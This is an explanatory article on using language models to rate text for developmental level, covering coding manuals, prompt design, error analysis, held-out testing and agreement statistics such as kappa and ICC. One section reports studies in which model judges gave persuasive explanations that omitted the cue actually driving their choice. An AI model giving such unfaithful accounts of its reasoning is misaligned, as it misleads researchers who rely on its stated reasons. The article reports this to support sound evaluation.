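# Language models as raters of text: reliability, validity and developmental coding

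## Coding text for developmental level

Developmental coding assigns text to a level in a sequence that, according to a psychological theory, people pass through as they mature. The text may be an interview transcript, an essay or a list of completed sentences. For decades the coders were specialists who had spent months learning a scoring manual. Researchers now also give the manual, or instructions drawn from it, to a large language model and ask it for the level. Whether the model's rating can replace the specialist's depends on what specialists do and how well they do it.

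Researchers code text for developmental level using a coding scheme, which is a written set of categories or levels, derived from a theory, with rules for assigning text to them. People who apply the scheme, called human coders, usually learn by scoring texts that an expert has already scored and checking the manual wherever the scores differ, until their scores match the expert's often enough.

### Loevinger's sentence completion test

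The Washington University Sentence Completion Test has the most heavily researched coding scheme. The psychologist Jane Loevinger built the test to measure ego development, her name for changes in the frame of reference through which a person sees the social world. Cohn and Westenberg (2004), in *Intelligence and Maturity*, report its use in more than 300 studies and 11,000 people. Test-takers complete 36 sentence stems, such as "Raising a family…" and "When people are helpless…", in their own words.

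The table below lists the eight levels of Loevinger's scheme, with a rough description of each and the number of completions at that level, out of 43,933 from several laboratories. Madl and Cook-Greuter (2026) used these completions to develop an automated scorer in *Automated scoring of adult ego development from sentence completions*. The last column gives the nearest stage in Robert Kegan's theory (described later), based on the alignment in Murray's (2020) *Investigating the Validity of the Ogive Aggregation Method*. Murray warns that levels in different theories rarely line up exactly.

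| Loevinger's level | Typical concern | Completions at this level | Nearest Kegan stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2 Impulsive | immediate wants | 418 | 1 |
| E3 Self-Protective | advantage, control, not getting caught | 1,751 | 2 |
| E4 Conformist | rules, belonging, appearances | 10,171 | 3 |
| E5 Self-Aware | exceptions to rules, inner feelings | 15,667 | – |
| E6 Conscientious | self-chosen standards, long-term goals | 12,139 | 4 |
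| E7 Individualistic | individuality, differing points of view | 3,194 | – |
| E8 Autonomous | conflicting needs, other people's independence | 579 | 5 |
| E9 Integrated | reconciling inner conflicts | 14 | – |

The coder rates each completion without regard to the other 35. The manual arranges example completions by stem, level and theme. The coder looks for an example or group of examples that resembles the new completion, and uses general descriptions of the levels if none fits. Loevinger's manual has over 2,000 response categories. According to Murray, later manuals in the same tradition have more than 300 pages and 16,000 examples, and learning to score from them takes many months under close supervision.

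Those later manuals come mostly from Susanne Cook-Greuter, a student of Loevinger's who revised the scheme and split its top level in two, and from colleagues who followed her. Terri O'Fallon, who had scored with Cook-Greuter's manual, developed a different system, STAGES, with twelve levels numbered 1.0 to 6.5. Its 38-page manual has no bank of examples. Instead, the coder determines the level by deciding whether a completion deals with concrete things, with subtler ones such as thoughts and feelings, or with awareness itself; whether its focus is individual or collective; and whether its stance is passive or active.

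In either tradition, the 36 ratings are then combined into one level for the person, the total protocol rating. One person's completions normally spread over three or four levels, and coders may even take a narrower spread as a sign of rigidity. Someone who can reason at a high level still writes plenty of short, offhand completions, such as "Raising a family… is a joy", because they aren't trying to score well. Loevinger therefore gave more weight to the higher, rarer responses instead of averaging the ratings, using a series of cutoffs known as the ogive rule.

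In the STAGES version, the coder checks the highest levels first. Four completions at 5.0 or above are enough for a level in that range. Otherwise, the coder assigns the first of these levels with enough completions at or above it: 4.5 with six, 4.0 with nine, 3.5 with fourteen, or 3.0 with seventeen. If none qualifies, the coder checks upward from the lowest level, where seven low completions are enough for a low level. If that check also finds no level, the coder assigns 2.5.

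Suppose a person has five completions rated 4.5, five rated 4.0, twelve rated 3.5, ten rated 3.0 and four rated 2.5. The mean is about 3.5, but the rule gives 4.0 because ten completions reach 4.0 and only five reach 4.5. Raising one completion from 4.0 to 4.5 would change the person's level to 4.5, while lowering two from 4.0 to 3.5 would change it to 3.5. Murray's reasons for abandoning the rule include this sensitivity, the arbitrary cutoffs and errors in the probability argument behind them. His replacement takes the mean of the six highest ratings, multiplies it by 1.2 and subtracts 1. This formula gives the same person 4.3, and raising one completion from 4.0 to 4.5 adds only 0.1. The choice of formula matters for both human and machine raters because it can remove or amplify small errors on single completions.

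### How well trained coders agree

For single completions on Loevinger's test, Cohn and Westenberg report that exact agreement between coders averages about 85%, and agreement within one level is often close to 95%. Reported agreement on a person's overall level varies more. Madl and Cook-Greuter cite a range of 60% to 86% for Loevinger's system, with 79% in one fairly recent study. For Cook-Greuter's system, they cite about 85% among scorers she trained and 72% in a study whose scorers she had not trained. Certification in her system requires an 85% exact match.

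The history of STAGES suggests that training explains much of this spread. O'Fallon's first three trainees learned the system before it had a finished manual, and their exact agreement was well below 85%. Murray (2023) reports in *A Response to "An Examination of the STAGES Scoring System"* that a later certified group averaged 98% agreement on whole protocols and 93% on single completions. Murray works closely with O'Fallon, so these are the developers' own figures.

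Everyday research practice can be less strict than certification. In *A growing concern for meaning*, a study of ego development and well-being, a rater with four weeks of training scored an 18-stem form of Loevinger's test, and a more experienced rater then checked the scores. This check catches mistakes but does not measure how often the two would have agreed if each had scored alone. Researchers would want to know that rate before asking a model to do as well as "a human".

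### Kohlberg's and Kegan's stages

Lawrence Kohlberg's scheme covers moral reasoning. An interviewer presents a dilemma, most famously that of Heinz, whose dying wife needs a drug he cannot afford, and asks whether he should steal it and why. The coder sets the yes or no aside and scores the reasons. Kohlberg described six stages:

1. avoiding punishment
2. serving one's own interests through fair exchange
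3. being a good person in the eyes of those close by
4. upholding law and social order
5. respecting a social contract and the rights that laws should protect
6. following universal ethical principles

The standard manual, Colby and Kohlberg's *The measurement of moral judgment* (1987), has two volumes. The first reviews the theory and the evidence on reliability and validity, and the second contains the scoring system in three interchangeable forms.

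Kegan's theory is about what people can step back from and examine, and what they assume without noticing. Berger's *Using the Subject-Object Interview to Promote and Assess Self-Authorship* describes the four stages found in adults. At stage 2, the self-sovereign mind, people attend mainly to their own needs and cannot yet hold another person's perspective alongside their own. At stage 3, the socialized mind, they have taken in the views of people and groups they trust and rely on those views to decide what is right. At stage 4, the self-authored mind, they have their own standards and use them to judge between competing expectations. At stage 5, the self-transforming mind, which is very rare, they see that their own system of standards is incomplete too.

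The scheme has four transitional steps between each pair of neighbouring stages. Coders usually write the steps from stage 3 to stage 4 as 3(4), 3/4, 4/3 and 4(3). The dominant stage comes first, and brackets mark a stage that is only just appearing or has nearly gone. This notation can confuse readers who compare studies, because in Cook-Greuter's numbering 3/4 is a full level, which Loevinger named Self-Aware.

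Kegan's instrument is an interview of 60 to 90 minutes, and a trained coder later reads the transcript. The participant chooses a story, and the interviewer keeps asking what was hardest about it or what was most at risk. The interviewer has to probe because the stages are cumulative, so a person at stage 4 can still speak in stage 3 terms. Unless the interviewer pushes to the limit of the person's understanding, nobody can tell whether the stage 3 talk is the most complex reasoning that person can do. A coder or model working from the transcript can judge only the reasoning that the interviewer drew out.

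### Structure and content

Developmental schemes are harder to apply than most schemes for sorting text, chiefly because they score the structure of a person's reasoning. Berger defines content as what people think about, and structure as how they think about it, including their hidden assumptions about authority and about what anyone can know. Topic, opinion and vocabulary all belong to content. Two invented answers to the same question, whether to tell a manager as soon as a project starts going wrong, show the difference. The first speaker answers:

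"Yes, immediately. Transparency and integrity are fundamental values in our organisation, and my manager has placed considerable trust in me. If she discovered I'd concealed something she would be so disappointed, and I couldn't bear that."

The second answers:

"Yes, immediately. She'll be cross, and I won't enjoy it. But I've thought about what I owe the people I work for, and keeping quiet isn't part of it. If she asked me to sit on bad news, I'd refuse."

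Both speakers hold the same opinion. In Kegan's terms, the first answer looks like stage 3, because the speaker takes her standard from the organisation and what she stands to lose is her manager's good opinion. The second looks like stage 4, because the speaker has her own standard and can weigh the manager's displeasure against it. A rater who went by vocabulary would wrongly rank the first answer higher, because it uses longer words and is the one that talks about values and integrity. Neither answer is conclusive. If asked what she would do if the organisation stopped caring about transparency, the first speaker might show that she has thought the issue through for herself.

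The levels are also ordered, so some errors are larger than others. Rating an E5 text as E6 is a small error, while rating it as E8 gives a very different picture of the person, but both count equally as misses in a percentage of exact matches. The uneven distribution of levels causes another problem. In the collection of 43,933 completions, levels E4 to E6 make up 86% and E9 has only fourteen completions. A rater who labelled every completion E5 without reading it would match the human label 36% of the time, and failing to recognise E9 at all would barely lower a rater's agreement. Human coders also have trouble with the highest levels, since scoring the top two in Cook-Greuter's manual depends more on general rules than on examples.

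### Why researchers want a model rater

A model rater is a language model instructed to apply a coding scheme to text. Other writers call it an "LLM judge" or "LLM coder" (LLM stands for large language model). Its appeal in this field is mostly practical, because a model can score thousands of completions in the time a person needs for a few protocols. In 2020 Murray knew of only four organisations that offered scoring and certification for the sentence completion test, and by 2023 O'Fallon had certified a little over twenty scorers. Nobody had run a population-scale study with the test, partly because scoring is slow and expensive. Madl and Cook-Greuter describe expert scoring as a bottleneck for both research and clinical use, and say that certified scorers need continual recalibration to keep their scoring consistent with one another.

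Researchers have used computers to code text since the 1960s, when the General Inquirer, a Harvard program, counted words from fixed category lists. By 2020 there was an automated scorer for STAGES, which Murray judged less accurate than a person but good enough for studies of groups of twenty or more. With language models, researchers can now describe the coding scheme in ordinary prose, as *Leveraging on large language model to classify sentences* did with the STAGES rules.

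### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a text receives the same score when a second rater scores it or the same rater scores it again. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting that score as a measure of the intended construct, in this case developmental level. Evaluating a model rater therefore means asking separately whether it agrees with human coders, whether it gives consistent scores across repeated runs, and whether its scores measure developmental level as the theory defines it.

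Suppose a bathroom scale reads 4 kg too high. Someone who weighs 70 kg steps on it five times and sees 74 every time. The readings are perfectly consistent, but they differ from those of every properly adjusted scale and mislead anyone who takes them for the person's weight. A model that placed every text one level too high would likewise repeat its error on every run. The faulty scale still ranks people correctly by weight, so its readings would correlate perfectly with those of a good scale without ever matching them. The answer to the first question therefore depends heavily on which statistic a study reports.

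How well a model performs also depends on whose ratings it has to match. The human rating used as the standard of comparison is called the reference label. Cook-Greuter herself assigned the reference labels for all 851 protocols on which she and Madl tested their scorer. Her judgment is the accepted standard for her own system, but the test measures agreement with only one rater.

A dispute over STAGES concerned the difference between agreement and validity. Kristian Merckoll objected that O'Fallon's system and Cook-Greuter's gave the same person the same level much less than 85% of the time. Murray replied that the 85% standard is meant for two people using one scheme, whereas comparing two schemes tests whether they measure roughly the same construct. For that test he preferred weighted kappa, which gives credit for near misses, and by that measure the two systems agreed very strongly.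 Murray's distinction is sound, but a difference in level still matters to the person being scored, because coaches give quite different advice to people at neighbouring levels.

Even close agreement between a model and good human coders would leave the third question open, because both could be giving higher levels to people who simply write well. Evidence against that explanation has to come from outside the ratings. Cohn and Westenberg pooled 52 independent correlations between ego level and intelligence, from 5,648 people, and found an average of .30, which is too low for the test to be just a measure of intelligence. They also reviewed 16 studies that related ego level to outcomes such as aggressive behaviour while holding intelligence constant, and 94% of the statistical tests in those studies still found a significant relation. Human coders assigned all of those levels, so the evidence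 carries over to a model's ratings only if the model responds to the same features of the text as the coders did.

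## Turning a scoring manual into a model's rating

A model rater relies on what it learned before the study and on the prompt, the text the researcher gives it, rather than on months spent learning the manual. The researcher therefore has to decide how much of the manual to include in the prompt, which answers to allow, and how to turn those answers into a score for a person.

### One completion, from stem to score

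The researcher first chooses the unit, which is the amount of text that receives one rating. In Loevinger's manual, the unit is a single sentence completion, such as "When someone asks me to compromise… I work out what I can't give up and bend on the rest." Kegan's interview has no preset unit, so the researcher can submit the whole transcript or cut it into passages. Cutting it makes each rating easier to check but may separate an answer from the remarks that explain it.

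A program then sends the completion to the model with instructions. The wording of this sample prompt is invented, and it covers only four of Loevinger's eight levels to keep it short:

```
Rate one sentence completion. Return exactly one level.

At E4, the writer goes by rules, approval or what others expect. At E5, the writer notices inner feelings or exceptions to a rule but has no clear standard for deciding. At E6, the writer decides by self-chosen standards or long-term goals. At E7, the writer also sees that other people's standards differ and takes them seriously.

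Ignore spelling, length and whether the answer is admirable.
If two levels fit equally well, return the lower one.

Example
Stem: When someone asks me to compromise...
Completion: I say yes, because nobody likes a difficult person.
Level: E4

Now rate this one
Stem: When someone asks me to compromise...
Completion: I work out what I can't give up and bend on the rest.

Return JSON with "reason" (at most 15 words), then "level".
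```

The model should return something like this:

```
{"reason": "Decides by own priorities, not by rules or approval.",
 "level": "E6"}
```

A language model produces text one word or word fragment at a time, and each one depends on everything before it. The definitions, the example and the completion can all affect the label. So can the reason, because here it comes before the label.

A single line of the prompt can change the ratings a good deal. The model would rate an E8 completion as E7 or lower, because the prompt's list of levels omits E8. The rule for ties lowers the rating of every borderline completion, so a researcher should include such a rule only if the scoring manual has it.

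The program repeats the process for the other 35 completions. Ordinary code should then combine the labels into the person's level, because this step is arithmetic. If the researcher instead submits the whole protocol and asks for one level, the model weighs the completions itself, and nobody can check that weighing against the manual's cutoffs.

Errors on single completions do not always cancel out when the ratings are combined into an overall score. Suppose all 36 of a person's completions belong at 3.5 in the STAGES system, but a model rates six of them 4.0 and another six 3.0. The cutoff rule still gives 3.5. Murray's formula gives 3.8 instead of the 3.2 that correct ratings would produce, because it uses only the six highest ratings, and here those are the six that were too high.

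### Naming the theory or spelling out the rules

The shortest prompt names the construct and relies on what the model learned about it in training. *From Llama to language* (Dauphin and Siefert, 2025) compared this approach with a much more detailed prompt. The study used the Social Cognition and Object Relations Scale, on which clinical psychologists rate stories and memories from 1 to 7 for how maturely the narrator understands people and relationships. The instrument has eight scales, and human raters train for 8 to 12 weeks.

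The two psychologists, each with more than 15 years' experience of the system, turned rating rules, explanations and warnings about common mistakes from the manual into instructions. They tried these on the model Llama 2 with ten practice narratives. When the model gave a wrong rating, they asked it to explain the rating, gave it the correct one and asked it to suggest changes to the prompt. The psychologists decided on the changes themselves. They repeated this until agreement on each scale reached a preset minimum.

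They then used the finished prompts to have two other chatbots from 2023, GPT-4 and Claude 2, rate 58 narratives that master assessors had rated. For comparison, they tried two simpler prompts. The basic one had only the scale's name and the meaning of its endpoints (1 is immature, 7 is mature), and the middle one had a brief description of four points on the scale. The table gives the intraclass correlation between the assessors' ratings and the average of the two chatbots' ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

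| Scale | Name only | Brief descriptions | Refined rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity of how people are described | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Understanding of why people act as they do | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Handling of aggression | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Emotional investment in relationships | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Emotional tone | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Mean of all eight scales | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.77 |

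The chatbots could rate emotional tone without rules, but without them they failed on complexity and causal understanding, the two scales closest to what developmental schemes call structure. Some of the 0.77 comes from averaging the chatbots' ratings, since each chatbot alone reached 0.70. The 58 narratives also appear to include the ten practice ones, which probably makes the refined prompts look slightly better than they are. Dauphin and Siefert did not measure the effect of each edit, so we can't tell from their study which parts of the long prompts improved the ratings.

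In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) compared one-line task descriptions with the full instructions given to human coders. Two of their three tasks resemble developmental coding, because coders placed players' messages from economic games on an ordered scale, by how many steps ahead a player reasons about the others. With the one-line descriptions, GPT 5.4 matched the human label for 47% of messages on one of these tasks and 50% on the other. With the full instructions, it matched 81% on both. The third task was to recognise promises, and there the full instructions raised accuracy only from 73% to 74%, presumably because the everyday meaning of "promise" was already enough.

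In Çelebi and Penczynski's study, the rules for assigning categories were the most important part of the prompt. With those included, adding the theory and a description of the game made little difference for the larger models, and the smaller ones did better with less of this background. Formatting and telling the model to act as an expert had no reliable effect. The study used only messages on which two human annotators had agreed, which removed many of the hard cases, so the accuracy figures are somewhat inflated.

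In *Improving Alignment Between Human and Machine Codes*, Anglin, Milan and colleagues (2025) found that wording mattered much more. They built 50 prompts for each of three psychological constructs by randomly combining reasonable definitions, task instructions and criteria. One construct was positive meaning making, in which a person reports a good change that came from a bad experience. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only if the model finds most of the texts that humans marked and marks few others. On this construct, Llama 3.3 scored 0.33 with the worst prompt and 0.66 with the best.

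Çelebi and Penczynski, by contrast, paraphrased their full instructions with almost no effect on accuracy. They argue that a model is sensitive to wording when the prompt underspecifies the categories or the model is small. If they are right, a researcher can test a prompt by rewording it. Large changes in the labels suggest that the rules need more detail.

A model may not follow a scoring manual even when it is given the full set of rules. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, put definitions under the wrong category names, as if the definition of a march were listed under "rally". On news reports of protests, the small model Mistral-7B followed the definition in 11% of cases and kept to the original category in 56%. It kept to the original category more often after further training on human-labelled texts. Mamaev (2026), in *Measuring Definition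 Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, ran a milder test, swapping definitions that scholars dispute for concepts such as terrorism. This always changed more labels on average than paraphrasing one definition did. Models therefore respond to definitions, but a familiar category name can weaken that response.

Loevinger's "Conformist" and "Autonomous" are everyday words with special meanings, so the same could happen in developmental coding. Replacing the names with codes such as E4 does not always help. Tai and Li (2026) tried this with two political coding schemes in *When F1 Is Not Enough*. It made little difference in one and lowered performance on the category they were studying in the other.

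### The Muse benchmark

Muse is a research assistant built at the RAND Corporation, where more than 400 people use it to code interviews and other texts. In *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant*, Matveyenko, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested it on ten datasets that humans had already coded. They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Their best settings for GPT-4o were five texts per call, four examples, a short reason before the answer, and a score from 1 to 10 for how well the code fits. The table shows the effect of changing one setting while keeping the others.

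| Setting | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Best combination | 0.545 |
| Ten texts per call instead of five | 0.521 |
| Yes or no instead of a score from 1 to 10 | 0.513 |
| No reason | 0.508 |
| No examples | 0.499 |

The differences are small and each figure has a margin of error of about 0.12, so the order of the rows is only weak evidence about which choice matters most. The 1-to-10 score also had an unfair advantage over the yes-or-no answer, which has no cutoff to adjust, because the researchers picked the cutoff between "applies" and "does not apply" that gave the best kappa on the same texts.

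The benchmark's best-known result is a kappa of 0.70 on 12 clearly defined codes. It comes from averaging the scores of three models (GPT-4.1, o3 and Grok 3) and using a separate cutoff for each code, again chosen on the texts being scored. With one cutoff for all 12 codes, kappa was 0.66. Across all the codes, kappa was 0.61 with separate cutoffs and 0.55 with a single cutoff. Codes that called for more interpretation, such as whether a post is hate speech or favours Catalan independence, averaged only 0.23.

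Developmental levels have detailed definitions, like the 12 clear codes, but assigning them takes a lot of interpretation, so the 0.70 can't be used to predict results for developmental coding. The 0.23 can't be used either, because Matveyenko and colleagues rated the quality of the hate speech and Catalan datasets at only 6 and 4 out of 10, and poor definitions or inconsistent human coding may explain part of the disagreement.

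### Examples

Examples help most when the instructions are brief. In Çelebi and Penczynski's two reasoning tasks, adding the manual's worked examples to one-line instructions raised GPT 5.4's accuracy by 37 and 20 percentage points. Adding them to the full rules raised accuracy by less than 3 points on either task, too little to rule out chance. Anglin and colleagues found the same pattern, and they also found that some sets of examples worked much worse than others.

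Loevinger's manual has thousands of examples, too many to include conveniently in every prompt. A program can search for the ones most similar to each new text, much as a human coder looks through the examples for a stem. Mishra and colleagues did this with reports of political violence, and Mistral-7B's F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.77. Random examples made performance worse. On the two tasks where the improvement was large, a plain vote among the similar texts' labels, without any language model, recovered 74% to 93% of it, so most of the gain came from the labels. Changing the labels on the examples also changed the model's answers, so a few wrongly scored examples could cause errors in many ratings.

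This kind of search has a particular weakness in developmental coding. It finds texts with similar wording and topics, but people can say similar things for reasons at different levels, as in the previous section's two answers about telling a manager bad news.

### One question or several

A model can choose a level in one step, or it can answer smaller questions and a program can combine the answers. The STAGES system suits the second approach because its human coders already work out the level from three separate questions. Separate answers also let the researcher see which one was wrong. But errors add up. If the model answers each question correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, all three answers are correct only 73% of the time.

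A related choice is whether to ask about one criterion per call or all of them together. With six codes, Muse reached a kappa of about 0.64 when each code had its own call and between 0.57 and 0.60 when they shared one, though the shared call took only 55% to 65% as long. With fewer than about six codes, sharing worked better. It also worked better, by 0.18 on average, when the coding scheme limited how many codes a text could have, because the model could then compare the options. A completion has exactly one developmental level, so the model should likewise see all the levels together. When separate criteria share a call, however, a general impression can carry over from one to another.

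Putting several texts into one call saves time and money. In Muse's test with six codes, when each code had its own call, kappa was 0.64 or 0.65 whether a call contained 5, 10 or 20 texts. Calls with 20 texts took less than a third as long per text as those with 5. Loevinger's manual requires each sentence completion to be rated separately, and a model that receives all 36 from one person cannot be relied on to do that, so the completions in a call should come from different people.

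### Why a stated reason is not proof

A model's reason can influence its label only if the model writes the reason first, and even then the benefit for coding is uncertain. Anglin and colleagues found no significant gain from asking for step-by-step reasoning when the prompt had no examples. Çelebi and Penczynski switched on GPT 5.4's built-in reasoning, in which the model generates a long working text before it answers. With one-line instructions, accuracy fell by 11 points on one reasoning task and rose by 20 on the other. With the full rules, accuracy hardly changed on either task.

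A model's reasons are still useful for finding gaps in a coding scheme. In *Bridging Human and Machine Perspectives*, Jiang, Corrigan and colleagues (2025) coded interviews for relationships formed through a shared interest in the arts. GPT-4o marked a passage that both researchers had passed over, about a friendship with a school janitor who also liked poetry. After reading the model's reason, they widened their definition.

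A model's explanation for a label may be convincing yet have nothing to do with how the model chose it. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), models chose the better of two answers, one marked as new and the other as old, and then chose again with the marks swapped. They consistently favoured the answer marked "new", but their explanations did not mention the mark. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) likewise warns that model judges can give persuasive explanations based on features that did not cause the decision. Dauphin and Siefert found their chatbots' explanations compelling and similar to those of human experts, which is encouraging but does not show that the chatbots used the experts' rules.

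Changing the text is a better test of why the model gave a rating. If it gave the completion about compromise an E6 because the writer decides by her own priorities, a clumsier version with the same reasoning should also get E6. Another version, "I work out what they'd hold against me and bend on the rest", keeps most of the wording but replaces her priorities with other people's approval, so it should get a lower rating.

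### Error analysis

Researchers improve a prompt by studying the texts on which the model and the human coders disagree. Tai and Li set out a procedure for this. They first find the categories with the most errors and the categories the model confuses them with, and then read five to ten of the affected texts for each pattern. Suppose the human coder gave the completion about compromise E5 and the model gave it E6. There are four possible explanations:

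- The written rules clearly support E5, so the model made a mistake.
- The rules clearly support E6, so the human label is doubtful.
- The rules do not say whether "what I can't give up" counts as a self-chosen standard, and a clearer sentence would settle it.
- Settling the case would take a new decision about what the level means, which is a matter for the theory's experts.

Tai and Li change the wording only in the third case, and only if the same problem recurs in most of the texts they read. This guards against rewriting a rule because of one odd text. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) cites earlier research in which people without AI expertise tended to do that. Tai and Li revised a rule in a scheme for coding reports of political violence in Pakistan, for example, because the model often labelled unexplained killings as assassinations. The rule covered any body found with bullet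 wounds, so they added a requirement that the report indicate deliberate targeting.

Clearer rules help people as well. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a revised coding scheme raised agreement between human coders from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models came close to 0.64. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

The Muse team concluded that most of the errors they examined did not really come from the model. In one dataset, they judged that the human label departed from the written definition in 66% of the cases where only the model had applied a code and 74% of those where only the humans had. These percentages need some caution because the people judging the errors could read the model's reasons but had none from the original human coders.

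### Why the test needs new texts

A researcher who has used texts to improve a prompt cannot use them again to measure how good the prompt is. The changes may fit the peculiarities of those texts, and the best of many prompts may score well partly by luck. Suppose 50 prompts are all correct 70% of the time, and a researcher tests each one on 100 texts. If their errors were independent, the best would score about 80% by chance. Real prompts share many errors, so the effect is smaller, but the best prompt's score still tends to overstate its accuracy.

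Jiang and colleagues revised their prompt until the model and both researchers agreed on all ten interview passages. With the same prompt, the model's F1 on 100 new passages was 0.82 to 0.83. Tai and Li's changes to the violence scheme also included a clearer rule for the category "Other". The changes raised the F1 for that category from 0.40 to 0.57 on the texts Tai and Li had studied, but only from 0.43 to 0.54 on new ones.

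Anglin and colleagues divided their texts into three groups by participant, because one person's texts resemble each other. They used a quarter of the participants to choose prompts and examples, half to compare techniques, and the last quarter only once, for the final test. In that test, GPT-4 reached an F1 of 0.89 for gratitude, 0.70 for negative core beliefs and 0.76 for positive meaning making. Following this method with sentence completions means keeping all 36 from one person in the same group and excluding from the test any completion used as an example in the prompt.

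A prompt needs to be tested again with each new model. Tai and Li developed their changes to the violence scheme with Llama, and the changes also helped Google's Gemma. But in their other scheme, which sorted politicians' statements by who gets credit or blame, one change raised Gemma's F1 on one category by 0.04 and lowered Llama's by 0.03.

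## Measuring agreement with human coders

Testing a model on new texts produces two labels for each text, one from the model and one from a human coder. Several statistics can summarise how well the labels match, and they can give very different impressions of the same ratings. In the invented example below, a human coder and a model each assigned the same 100 interview passages to stage 3, stage 4 or the transitional stage 3/4. The example uses one transitional step instead of Kegan's four to keep the arithmetic short.

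| | Model: 3 | Model: 3/4 | Model: 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: 3 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 30 |
| Human: 3/4 | 8 | 20 | 7 | 35 |
| Human: 4 | 2 | 12 | 21 | 35 |
| Total | 30 | 40 | 30 | 100 |

### Exact agreement and near misses

Percent agreement is the share of texts to which both raters gave the same label. Here it is 20 + 20 + 21, or 61%. Agreement within half a stage also counts the 35 passages on which the labels are one step apart, for a total of 96%.

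The second figure is easy to reach on a short scale. A model that answered 3/4 every time, without reading the passages, would be within half a stage of the human coder on all 100, and its exact agreement would be 35%. Both percentages should therefore be compared with what a rater could achieve without any skill.

### Kappa and weighted kappa

Cohen's kappa makes that comparison. McHugh, in a 2012 introduction to the statistic, explains that the statistician Jacob Cohen was concerned about raters who guess when they do not know the answer, because some of their guesses will match. The formula is:

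kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each label. The human coder and the model both put 30% of passages at stage 3, so if their choices were unrelated, they would both choose stage 3 for 0.30 × 0.30 = 9% of passages. The same calculation gives 14% for stage 3/4 and 10.5% for stage 4, a total of 33.5%. Kappa is then (0.61 − 0.335) / (1 − 0.335) = 0.41, so the raters got 41% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The model that always answers 3/4 gets a kappa of 0.

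Percent agreement is often much higher than kappa. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as judges on one benchmark of chatbot answers and found a gap of 34 to 41 percentage points for every model.

Plain kappa treats a confusion between 3 and 4 as no worse than one between 3 and 3/4. Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily, and the quadratic version uses the square of the distance, *d*, between the two labels:

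weighted kappa = 1 − (sum of *d*² × observed share) / (sum of *d*² × share expected by chance)

In the example, 35% of passages are one step apart and 4% are two steps apart, so the upper sum is 0.35 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.51. By chance, 47% of passages would be one step apart and 19.5% two steps apart, so the lower sum is 1.25. Quadratic-weighted kappa is 1 − 0.51/1.25 = 0.59. With linear weights, which use the distance without squaring it, kappa is 0.50, so a study has to report which weights it used.

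Weighted kappa can be high even when the rate of exact matches is low, as in the dispute over STAGES. It also doesn't show whether the model's errors were mostly scores that were too high or too low.

### Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The main advantage of Krippendorff's alpha is its flexibility. James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus* that it works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with categories, ordered levels or numbers. This helps when several human coders share the work and each rates only some of the texts. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) warns that Cohen's kappa is valid only for one fixed pair of raters, and that researchers who use it for other designs get a wrong estimate with no sign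 of the error.

The researcher has to choose how alpha measures the distance between labels. In the example, alpha is 0.42 if every mismatch counts equally and 0.59 with squared distances. When two raters have labelled everything, alpha and kappa are close but not equivalent, although James describes them as equivalent. Kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own use of the labels, while alpha pools the two raters' labels. The difference matters when one rater is stricter than the other.

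The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for numerical ratings, such as a person's average level. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. For text ratings, the variance of interest is the variance between texts. There are two main versions:

consistency ICC = text variance / (text variance + random error)

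absolute-agreement ICC = text variance / (text variance + rater variance + random error)

Rater variance comes from steady differences in how strictly raters score. The consistency version of the intraclass correlation leaves this variance out, so this correlation can be high even if one rater always scores well above the other.

### When every rating is half a stage too high

Suppose the model had rated every passage half a stage higher, so that 3 became 3/4, 3/4 became 4, and 4 became 4/5. The table shows the effect, with the three stages and their midpoints treated as evenly spaced numbers.

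| Statistic | Original ratings | Half a stage higher |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 61% | 20% |
| Agreement within half a stage | 96% | 83% |
| Average difference, in stages | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.41 | −0.06 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Alpha, squared distances | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Absolute-agreement ICC | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Consistency ICC | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.59 | 0.59 |

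As with the bathroom scale that reads 4 kg too high, the correlation and the consistency ICC do not change. Exact agreement falls by two thirds, and kappa falls slightly below zero, meaning agreement is slightly worse than chance. A study that reported only the correlation would not reveal this disagreement.

Liljequist and colleagues therefore recommend calculating both versions of the ICC. If the consistency figure is clearly higher than the absolute one, the raters differ in strictness, and the study should report both. Which one matters more depends on how people will use the scores. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains that, for ratings of photographs, consistency is enough for picking the highest- and lowest-rated faces, but selecting faces above a fixed score requires absolute agreement. Similarly, a researcher could use the shifted ratings to test whether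 people at higher stages report more well-being, but a coach couldn't use them to tell whether a client has reached stage 4.

### Rare levels

If a code applies to 5 texts in 100, a coder who never assigns it is right about 95% of the texts but misses all 5 where it applies. Kappa is 0 because the agreement expected by chance is also 95%.

Researchers disagree about how to measure agreement when one answer is much more common than the others. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), kappa between two human annotators fell to 0.000 on some sets of texts where one of them had chosen the common answer every time. The study attributes this to a known paradox in which such an imbalance can make kappa very low despite high raw agreement. It also reports Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and stays high in these cases. The two statistics can differ widely. In *Rubric-Calibrated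 Preferences* (2026), annotators answered yes to one question in only 11.8% of cases, and their agreement on it was 0.41 by kappa and 0.85 by AC1.

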